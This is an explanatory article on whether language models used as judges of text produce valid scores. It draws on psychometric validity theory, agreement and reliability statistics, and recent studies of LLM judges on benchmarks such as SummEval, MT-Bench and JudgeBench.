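# The validity of language models as judges of text

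## Language models as judges and the meaning of validity

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text) that someone has prompted or trained to score, rank or label other text, most of which comes from other language models. Researchers have long paid people to rate a system's answers or summaries, but this is slow, and an LLM judge costs far less per text. The practice has spread quickly. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point to thousands of papers on it and argue that adoption has outpaced scrutiny. Researchers mostly check whether a judge scores consistently, and less often whether a score labelled "accuracy" measures accuracy. The second question is about validity, which psychologists and examiners were debating long before language models existed.

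### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge's prompt contains the text to assess and one or more rubric criteria, each a single named quality to score, such as fluency. It may also include a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary answer to compare with the text. The judge may give a score or label to one text at a time (the pointwise format) or state a preference between two texts (the pairwise format). Chehbouni and colleagues, following a survey by Li and colleagues, add a listwise format, in which the judge ranks a whole set. The judge can also explain its verdict or suggest improvements to the text.

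Pairwise and pointwise judgments provide different information. A pairwise judgment shows which of two summaries the judge prefers, but both could be terrible. Pointwise scores are little help in choosing a text when nearly every text gets a 4.

People use the verdicts in three ways. They measure models by averaging a judge's scores over a test set. They train models by feeding the scores or comments back as a signal of what to do more of. They also label data, for instance by marking which of a million posts contain abuse. The same flaw affects each use differently. If a judge overrates long texts by half a point, a comparison of two models that write at similar length barely changes, but a model in training is rewarded for padding, and everyone who downloads a labelled dataset gets the error with it.

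### A judge of news summaries

A judge might read a news article and a summary of it, then score the summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences. Relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content. Coherence is whether the sentences form an orderly whole. Consistency is whether the article supports the summary's claims. These criteria come from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to check judges.

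Suppose the article reports that a city council voted nine to two to spend $40 million on bridge repairs. The summary reads smoothly and gives the vote correctly, but puts the cost at $14 million. It deserves a high score for fluency and a low one for consistency. If the judge gives it a 5 for both, it is unclear what the 5 for consistency measures.

Fluency and consistency are constructs, qualities that someone wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Turning a construct into a number takes several decisions. *Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), separates four levels. The first is the background concept, everything people might mean by a word. "Fluent" can describe a speaker who does not hesitate, a foreigner with a good command of the language, or prose that reads easily. The second is the systematized concept, the definition that a researcher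 settles on, in this case that each sentence is grammatical and well written. The third is the scoring procedure, which for an LLM judge means the prompt, the scale, the format and the particular model. The fourth is the scores. On this account, a measurement is valid when the scores faithfully reflect the systematized concept.

Each of these steps can go wrong. SummEval's human annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, with instructions to consider individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues compared this with the prompts in three papers that used judges on the same benchmark. One paper wrote its own definition, which included spelling and punctuation, and cut the scale to three points. Another kept the original wording but told the judge that one star means "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. The third gave no definition and asked the judge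 either to give a score out of 10 or to choose which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage". That phrase brings in the source article, which has no bearing on whether a sentence is grammatical. All three papers report results for fluency, but those results may not measure the same quality.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements of the same thing. Validity is how far evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct, for a stated use. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* illustrates the difference with a weighing scale that always shows ten pounds less than the true weight, so its readings are perfectly reliable but not valid.

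Judges can fail in the same way, and in worse ways. In the invented figures below, fact-checkers have checked three summaries line by line to determine how consistent each is with its article. Three judges then score each summary five times.

| Summary | Fact-checkers | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 4, 2 |
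| R | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 |

Judges A and B give the same scores on every run. A is like the weighing scale, with every score one point too low. B ranks the summaries in exactly the reverse of the correct order, perhaps because it responds to polish and the least accurate summary is the most polished. C's scores vary from run to run, but they average 2, 3 and 4.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, a paper that urged computer scientists to adopt the social sciences' theory of measurement, write a measurement as the true value plus an error. It helps to split the error in two:

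score on run *n* = true value + *b* + *e*ₙ

Here *b* is the bias, which is the same on every run for a given summary, and *e*ₙ is noise that averages out to zero. Averaging *k* independent runs makes a judge more reliable, because it divides the variance of the noise by *k*, but it does not change *b*. C's scores for summary P have a variance of 0.8, so an average of five such runs has a variance of about 0.16. A's error on P stays at −1 however many runs are averaged.

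Unreliability is still a serious fault. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford's teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, and when scores are this unstable, it is hard to begin working out what they measure.

They compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias, but call the analogy rough. It is rough because whether Judge A's bias matters depends on what an editor does with its scores. An editor who only wants to know which summary is the most accurate gets the right answer from A, but an editor who uses the same scores to publish everything rated 3 or more will wrongly reject Q.

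### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach drew on political science, education and psychology to list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the judge of summaries.

| Kind of validity | What the evidence should show | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible. | A garbled summary does not get a 5 for fluency. |
| Content | The scoring covers all the relevant parts of the construct, and only those. | The instructions for consistency reach invented quotations and false causes as well as wrong figures. |
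| Convergent | The scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct. | Consistency scores rise and fall with the findings of careful fact-checkers. |
| Discriminant | Scores for one construct correlate with measures of another only as far as the two constructs are related. | Fluency and consistency scores come apart on the $14 million summary. |
| Predictive | The scores predict related things that played no part in the scoring. | Summaries with low consistency scores draw more requests for correction. |
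| Hypothesis | The scores bear out substantial expectations about the construct. | If theory holds that technical articles are harder to summarize faithfully, their summaries score lower on consistency. |
| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable. | Developers who tune a system to the scores do not end up with summaries that avoid all figures. |

These types of validity overlap. Jacobs and Wallach admit that predictive and hypothesis validity differ only in how interesting the prediction is, and that some traditions merge them. A single flaw can also violate several types of validity. Jacobs and Wallach's best example is a type of model that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy, but cost also depends on access to care, so the measure lacked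 content validity. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, although the country's health disparities would suggest, if anything, the opposite pattern. This is a failure of discriminant validity. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, which is a failure of predictive validity. As a consequence, the model widened the disparities. The proxy caused all these problems, and a check for any of these types of validity could have exposed it.

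Users of LLM judges tend to check only convergent validity, or agreement with another measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which users choose the rubric criteria, tune the prompt, score everything, and report how well the scores correlate with a reference metric, often human ratings. This evidence is only as good as the reference. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated creates false security. A reoffending risk score that counts arrests as crimes will agree with other scores that do the same. Likewise, if the human raters were in a hurry and missed the $14 million, a judge that also misses it will look accurate.

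When a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell why. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as social-science measurement, the fault may lie in the definition of the concept, in the scoring procedure, or in both. For example, if summaries with low consistency scores draw no more complaints than the rest, the researchers' definition of "consistency" may include many slips that no reader minds, or the prompt may be detecting the wrong errors.

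### The dispute over what validity is

The vocabulary of the seven kinds of validity comes from a long dispute among testing specialists, and parts of it remain unsettled. Bandalos (2018) traces its history in the textbook chapter *Validity*, from the early definition that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure through a period when specialists judged validity almost entirely by correlation. In 1946, the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything it correlates with.

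Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that correlation is enough when the tester cares only about some later result, called the criterion. An employer who wants good workers need not care what a test with blocks measures, provided it identifies them. But correlation is not enough when the test is supposed to measure a quality for which no criterion is fully trustworthy. In their example, a psychologist checks whether the way patients count the dots in a figure reveals "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist explains that the man was easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard for judging the test.

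Cronbach and Meehl proposed a nomological network in place of a single standard. This is a set of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. The network generates predictions, and the test gains support when they come true and loses it when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl would ask the user of an LLM judge to write the network down before looking at any scores. It might include the predictions that a planted false figure should lower a summary's consistency score, that a faithful paraphrase should leave the score unchanged, and that errors readers find later should cluster in the low-scoring summaries. They would not treat human ratings as the final test of validity. People first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but it later displaced that sense because it gave more regular results. For instance,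 a material's measured melting point hardly varied from sample to sample. An LLM judge could in principle displace its human raters in the same way, but it would have to fit the independent facts better than they do, which a high correlation with their ratings cannot establish.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as one overall judgment about what scores mean and whether they justify acting on them, and objected to splitting it into types. Content, correlations and consequences all inform that judgment. Messick explicitly applied this view to ratings and to the quality of products, so it also covers judges of summaries. There are two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the scoring leaves out part of the construct, as when a judge checks names and numbers for consistency but ignores invented motives. Construct-irrelevant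 variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a judge marks down an accurate summary for its unusual dialect, or raise them, as when a judge gives extra points for a confident tone.

Cronbach and Meehl had already shown how to roughly estimate the size of such contamination. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. The same calculation applies to a consistency score that correlates at 0.40 with length, provided that length and consistency are unrelated in the summaries being scored, which is often hard to establish. Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. For example,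 skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Messick would thus ask a judge's user what the scores leave out, what else affects them, and what happens to people when someone acts on them.

A table of seven kinds makes it easy to fall into a habit that Messick and others disliked. Bandalos quotes Anne Anastasi's 1986 complaint about researchers who tick off types of validity "in checklist fashion" whatever the test is for. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a way to decide which evidence matters. Researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores by setting it out as a chain of inferences and testing the weak links. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and support for an interpretation does not carry over to a use. Kane's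 approach would require a separate argument for each use of an LLM judge. "This judge ranks five summarization systems in roughly the order fact-checkers would" is a modest claim. "Training on this judge's scores will make a system more faithful" needs all the support for the modest claim and more, because training pushes the system towards whatever the judge rewards, including mistakes, and may produce summaries unlike any in the original check.

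Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that this uses one word for two incompatible concerns, whether scores mean what they should and whether anyone should use them in a given way. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, go further and make validity a property of the test itself again. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. Their definition excludes correlations and consequences, though these may still matter to a decision. Bandalos finds the dispute over whether tests or interpretations are valid unproductive, since validity relates a test, its scores, an interpretation and a use to one another. That seems right as a matter of wording, but the causal view does change how a judge would be validated. Researchers would have to establish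 whether consistency is one attribute or several, and then run an experiment in which they change $40 million to $14 million, alter nothing else, and see whether the score falls. Even a drop may not be enough, because *Rethinking psychological measurement validity*, which develops Borsboom's position, requires a sufficiently strong causal link, and a fall from 5 to 4.9 would be weak.

The two views of validity differ most clearly on scores that predict a quality without measuring it. In a collection where longer summaries contain more errors, a script that only counts words would predict the fact-checkers' findings fairly well. For Borsboom and colleagues, the script does not measure consistency, because correcting the cost of the bridge would not change its output. Under Kane's approach, a narrow use of the script could be justified, such as choosing which summaries in that collection a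 person should check first, but the claim that it measures consistency would not be. An LLM judge may behave partly like the script, and a high correlation with fact-checkers in one such collection would not show whether it does.

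## Agreement with human raters

Agreement with human ratings is the usual check on an LLM judge because the judge usually replaces human raters, so its users want to know whether people would have given the same scores. The check is also convenient, since it needs one dataset and produces one number.

As evidence of convergent validity, that number is only as good as the human ratings, and a formula shows how much their quality matters. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate at *r*₁ with human ratings, and that the human ratings correlate at *r*₂ with the construct. The judge's own correlation with the construct can then lie anywhere in the range

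*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.7 with the quality being measured, the judge's own correlation with that quality could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. If the first two correlations are both 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.62 and 1. High agreement with good raters is therefore strong evidence that the judge is valid, but it is often hard to tell whether the agreement is high or the raters are good.

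### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement includes lucky matches. Suppose that people and a judge each choose the better answer, A or B, in 100 pairs:

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose A | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| People choose B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs. But a judge that chose A 80% of the time without reading anything would match people on A in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs and on B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which makes 62% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the judge fills. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

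κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge agreed with people 80% of the time overall, but only half the time when they chose B. Because people chose A 70% of the time, a judge that always chose A would reach 70% agreement with a kappa of 0.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

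Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the two statistics diverge. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers voted on by human experts; JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. They gave every judge the same pairwise prompt, repeated many of the judgments three to five times, and swapped the order of the answers.

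On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Expressed as a percentage, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. This gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues blame chance agreement, but this explains only a small part of the MT-Bench gap. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

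*p*ₒ − κ = *p*ₑ(1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). At 85% agreement, kappa should then be about 0.78, yet they report about 0.48. Ties are a likelier cause of the low kappa than chance agreement. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie would score lower only on kappa. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. The 85% figure is still misleading, but mostly because it leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.

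The rankings are more troubling for anyone who validates a judge on a single benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench in the paper's tables, although the abstract puts the largest shift at 14 places. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because all 21 kappas lie within 13.5 points of one another, while on JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. Llama's kappa was close to the best on MT-Bench (0.47 against 0.51) but far below it on JudgeBench (0.28 against 0.88). A judge can therefore match people's preferences about as well as any other and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

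A model can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the most repeatable verdicts in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 across runs on MT-Bench. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

### How unreliable ratings cap a correlation

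Human ratings are noisy too. Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a total score from how far its parts vary together. The parts may be several raters who score the same texts, or several questions about the same quality. For *K* parts,

α = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total)

When the parts have equal variances, this simplifies to *K*r̄ / (1 + (*K* − 1)r̄), where r̄ is the average correlation between parts. Three raters whose scores correlate at 0.4 on average give an alpha of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. Ten such raters give 0.87.

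Random error in either set of scores pulls their correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of human ratings)

If a judge has a reliability of 0.95 and the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67, the correlation between them cannot exceed √(0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 0.80, even if the judge measures exactly what the raters measure. If the judge is compared with only one of those raters, whose reliability is 0.4, the maximum is about 0.62. An observed correlation of 0.6 would therefore be mediocre against the average of three raters but close to the maximum against one.

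Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this effect, called attenuation, but only for the random part of the error. If all three raters favour a confident tone, alpha counts their shared bias as reliable measurement.

The ceiling matters in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), which tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predict ratings of their behaviour. Each of 25 models answered 20 prompts five times. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 responses on five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The second column of the table gives an index of agreement among people on single responses, and the third gives the reliability of their average rating for each model. The last column gives the judges' correlation with people, corrected for the unreliability of the human averages and treating the judges as perfectly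 reliable.

| Quality | Human agreement, single responses | Human reliability, model averages | Human–judge correlation across models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness (caution, refusing) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

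Before the correction, the judges seem to match people best on guardedness, but after it they match best on verbosity. These figures are rough because they cover only 25 models (the 95% interval for the uncorrected verbosity correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.82), but they show how easily noise in the human ratings can be mistaken for a fault in the judge. Contreras also found that verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people, and interpreted the difference as a length bias in the judges. However, noise in the human ratings also attenuates the human correlation, and correcting for this raises it to about 0.79, which removes most of the difference.

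Averaging over many responses usually makes ratings more reliable, as it did for guardedness, but for verbosity reliability fell from 0.42 to 0.31. This is probably because reliability also depends on how much the rated items differ. Some prompts lead to far longer answers than others, so single responses vary widely, but the models' averages may be similar. Ratings used to rank models therefore need agreement on model averages, while those used to filter answers need it on single responses.

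A judge with acceptable overall results can also do poorly on one kind of item. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that passed the paper's overall thresholds on 485 items. Under the stricter of two prompts, however, it matched the benchmark's labels on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

### When a coefficient describes the texts

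Alpha computed on a judge's scores alone, without human labels, may have little to do with the judge. Zhu (2026) shows why in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that each contained a known subset of ten checklist points, which gave an error-free answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then marked each point as present or absent and got 4.7% of these verdicts wrong. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 (the version of alpha for yes-or-no items) was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the answer key.

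A flawless scorer gets the same middling "reliability" because the coefficient depends on whether the ten points tend to occur together. Zhu had scattered them almost at random, with an average correlation of 0.098, which gives an alpha of 0.52 under the simplified formula. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how widely the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Errors can even raise the coefficient, because a judge that is lenient about everything in one answer and strict about everything in another gives verdicts that correlate more strongly. Haiku's errors came in clusters, whereas scattered errors at the same rates would have given it a coefficient of about 0.47.

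Zhu finds similar problems with two statistics designed for pass-or-fail decisions. With pass marks of four to seven points, Haiku's decisions matched the key for 90% to 96% of answers. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was only 0.52 to 0.74. The Livingston–Lewis method gave an estimated accuracy of 75% to 88% for Haiku and only 75% to 85% for the key itself, because it estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of checklist points. That estimate may be useful to an examination board, but it reveals little about the judge. Zhu recommends reporting every such coefficient beside its value for the answer key, along with the judge's two error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which shows that it is too lenient. The study covers only one judge and artificial answers, but the objection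 applies to other judges too because it concerns what the formulas compute.

Another way to learn about the judge is to vary it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that explains each response by a hidden trait of the person and the properties of the question. In their version, the text takes the place of the person and the wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of the question. They gave seven judges four wordings of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that wording *p* gives text *j* a score of at least *k* is

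P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ₚ(θⱼ − *b*ₚₖ)))

Here θⱼ is the estimated quality of the text, *b*ₚₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring *k* or more, and *a*ₚ is how sharply the scores respond to quality. A judge must pass two checks before the researchers compare it with people. First, the spread of θ among texts with the same score must be nearly the same for all four wordings, with a coefficient of variation of at most 0.10. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality must come from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

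No judge passed both checks for every quality. On the SummEval summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed for relevance, consistency and fluency but failed for coherence, where its coefficient of variation was 0.29. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient was 0.92 for consistency, so a few typos or synonyms could change what its scores meant. The judges disagreed with the human raters in two ways. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' quality estimates rose steadily with the human scores, though at different rates, which suggests that the judges measured the same quality on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, so the judges were probably responding to something else.

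The method estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so a bias that persists across all four wordings counts as quality. Zhu also objects to the 70% rule. Choi and colleagues take a figure below 70% to mean that a model lacks the basic capability to judge, but the figure also falls when the texts are similar in quality. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.55 for factual consistency and about 0.9 for SummEval's other three qualities. It may be bad at checking facts, or too few of the summaries may have contained errors for it to find.

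In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a related statistical model to a different use, estimating which scores are hard to judge. They had 17 small open language models rate 1,600 SummEval summaries on four criteria. They then estimated the score each rater should give from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and how harshly raters treat each criterion. They counted a score as hard to judge when the actual ratings were far from these estimates. The language models' estimates of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.37, but their estimates of difficulty correlated with human disagreement at only 0.15. The second correlation may be lower partly because disagreement among eight people about one score is a noisy measure.

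The differences between qualities are harder to dismiss. If a score counts as hard when it is above the group's median, 75% of consistency scores were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. In the bridge repairs example, these judges would go wrong more often on whether the article supports the cost than on whether the sentences are in a sensible order, and the editor could not tell this from a single figure for overall agreement.

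### Items with several defensible ratings

The methods so far treat disagreement between raters mainly as error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that some items have more than one reasonable rating. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural setting, and whether a long answer is helpful can depend on the reader. The usual procedure makes each rater choose one option and then combines the choices into a single "gold" label, which conceals the ambiguity.

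Suppose that 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% do not. The raters may all be sure of their answers, or they may all think that both answers are defensible and have picked one only because they had to choose. The data are identical in both cases. But a platform that wants to remove any comment that at least 80% of people could reasonably call toxic would keep this one in the first case, where only 60% of raters accept the label, and remove it in the second, where all of them do.

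Guerdan and colleagues model rating as a series of steps. Each item starts with a distribution over the sets of answers that careful raters would accept. Lapses of attention distort that distribution, and requiring a single answer distorts it again. If a judge breaks ties differently from people, for example by calling every borderline comment toxic, its agreement with them will fall even if it identifies the same comments as borderline. Breaking ties the way people do will raise its agreement without making it any better at interpreting the comments.

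Allowing for questions with more than one reasonable answer can change which judge a user picks. The researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human ratings. The judge that ranked best under common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for this ambiguity. They recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option collects the same information, provided that raters must use it whenever both answers are defensible.

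### Labels that surface form gives away

Unambiguous labels can still be a poor test of a judge if a program can predict them without understanding the text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public label sets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors, which could not understand the answers, on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and patterns of characters. Four of the sets contain pairs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictors picked the preferred answer 54.7% of the time in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% for MT-Bench's human votes.

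RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by favouring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the design overcorrected, and always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. The problem can be far worse when labels are based on how the text was produced and nobody has judged the text independently. In one such set, a predictor that used only surface features was right on 99.6% of pairs, so even near-perfect agreement with those labels would not be evidence that a judge had understood anything.

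One proposed measure of a label set is its "validation power", which is the agreement that people can reach minus the agreement that the best predictor based on surface form can reach. Only agreement above that predictor's can show that a judge does more than react to form. Even a score well above it can overstate the judge's ability. Suppose that surface form gives the right answer in 67 of 100 pairs and that a judge agrees with people on 85. The judge might have got all 67 of those pairs right but only 18 of the 33 where form was misleading, which is barely better than chance. Reporting agreement on those 33 pairs separately would show whether this had happened.

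There are reasons not to dismiss these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues fitted their predictors to each set's own labels, whereas a prompted judge has usually had no such training. The patterns also transferred badly, with kappas of 0.16 and 0.11 in the only two cases where the researchers could test a predictor from one set on another. And people may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, in which case length is partly a sign of quality. The paper leaves this possibility open for MT-Bench.

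Its result is also hard to reconcile with that of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation (at most about 0.01) between the difference in length and the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench. Those judges agreed with most of the human votes, so if length drove the votes, it should have correlated with the verdicts too. Either the surface signal in the votes is mostly something other than length, or the measure of length bias failed to detect length's effect.

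### Where agreement is the right standard

For some uses, human opinion is the construct. If a platform's policy is to remove what its users consider toxic, a filter works well when it makes the decisions they would, and Guerdan and colleagues measure content-filtering performance this way. Human opinion is also the construct when the task is to predict which of two answers people will choose. In these cases, *r*₂ in the formula at the start of the section is 1, so the range shrinks to a single value and the judge's correlation with people is its correlation with the construct. The evaluator still has to sample the right people, and enough of them.

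Human ratings are also useful where they are not the final standard, because people are likely to make different mistakes from language models. In Contreras's study, models' questionnaire answers about their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of their behaviour but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against the LLM judges alone would have concluded that it was valid. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, from a single uncorrected test).

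Agreement depends heavily on which people do the rating. Cong and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the seven judges that had at least seven billion parameters. The rank correlation between the judges' and people's estimates of quality was 0.41 with all eight of SummEval's human raters, five of whom were crowd workers, and 0.69 with only the three experts.

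## Content validity and coverage of the quality judged

Content validity requires the scoring to cover the whole construct and nothing else. A language model and human raters can agree on every summary because they all check the figures but not the quotations, and their scores would then lack content validity. Evidence of content validity therefore comes from comparing the scoring with a definition of the construct, not with another set of scores.

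The content validity of an LLM judge depends on whether the rubric covers the construct and whether the model applies all of the rubric. Suppose an editor takes a summary's consistency with its article to have five parts: figures, names, quotations, causes, and the certainty with which claims are stated. If the rubric lists only figures and names, even a judge that follows it perfectly will pass an invented quotation. If the rubric lists all five parts but the model responds only to figures and names, the judge will also pass the invented quotation. Although the scores could be identical in both cases, the editor needs to add the missing parts to an incomplete rubric, whereas a model that ignores part of a complete rubric may need a separate prompt for each part or may have to be replaced.

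### Lawshe's content validity ratio

Testing specialists usually put the question of coverage to a panel of experts. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a widely used procedure for this in 1975, which Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, describe and recalculate. Each expert calls each item on a test "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *N* experts vote and *n*ₑ of them call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

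CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is −1 when no expert on the panel calls the item essential, 0 when half do, and 1 when all do. If 8 of 10 experts say that checking quotations is essential to judging consistency, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

Eight "essential" votes from a panel of ten narrowly fail Lawshe's test. An item passes only if a panel voting by coin toss would produce at least that many "essential" votes less than 5% of the time. Ten coins come up heads eight or more times in 5.5% of trials and nine or more times in 1.1%, so a panel of ten needs nine votes, a ratio of 0.8. A panel of 40 needs only 26 votes, a ratio of 0.3. Passing therefore means that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't require consensus, since 14 of those 40 experts may think the item dispensable.

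The wording of the question to the panel also matters. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* describes a questionnaire for medical students. Ten experts judged whether each item was essential, following Lawshe's method, and also rated its relevance on a four-point scale. An item passed the relevance check if at least 78% of them chose one of the top two points. Eight of the ten experts were therefore enough to pass an item on relevance, but eight "essential" votes are too few under Lawshe's method.

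Language models can do some of this work. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* compared eleven models with psychology students and academic experts at rating the relevance of test items. It queried each model repeatedly and treated the answers as a panel's ratings. The items included controls that were, in theory, irrelevant to the construct, so the study could measure accuracy as well as agreement. The panels from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed almost perfectly and identified the irrelevant items more accurately than the human panels did.

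The agreement is the weaker part of that result because Lawshe's test for chance agreement assumes that experts vote independently, and repeated answers from one model share that model's errors. The planted items are better evidence because their correct rating does not depend on the panel, but they were easy cases. The researchers limit their conclusion to items conceptually distant from the construct and advise using the models alongside human experts. A rubric criterion such as "mentions the result of the vote" would be harder, because one expert might put it under consistency and another under relevance.

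### What a rubric leaves out

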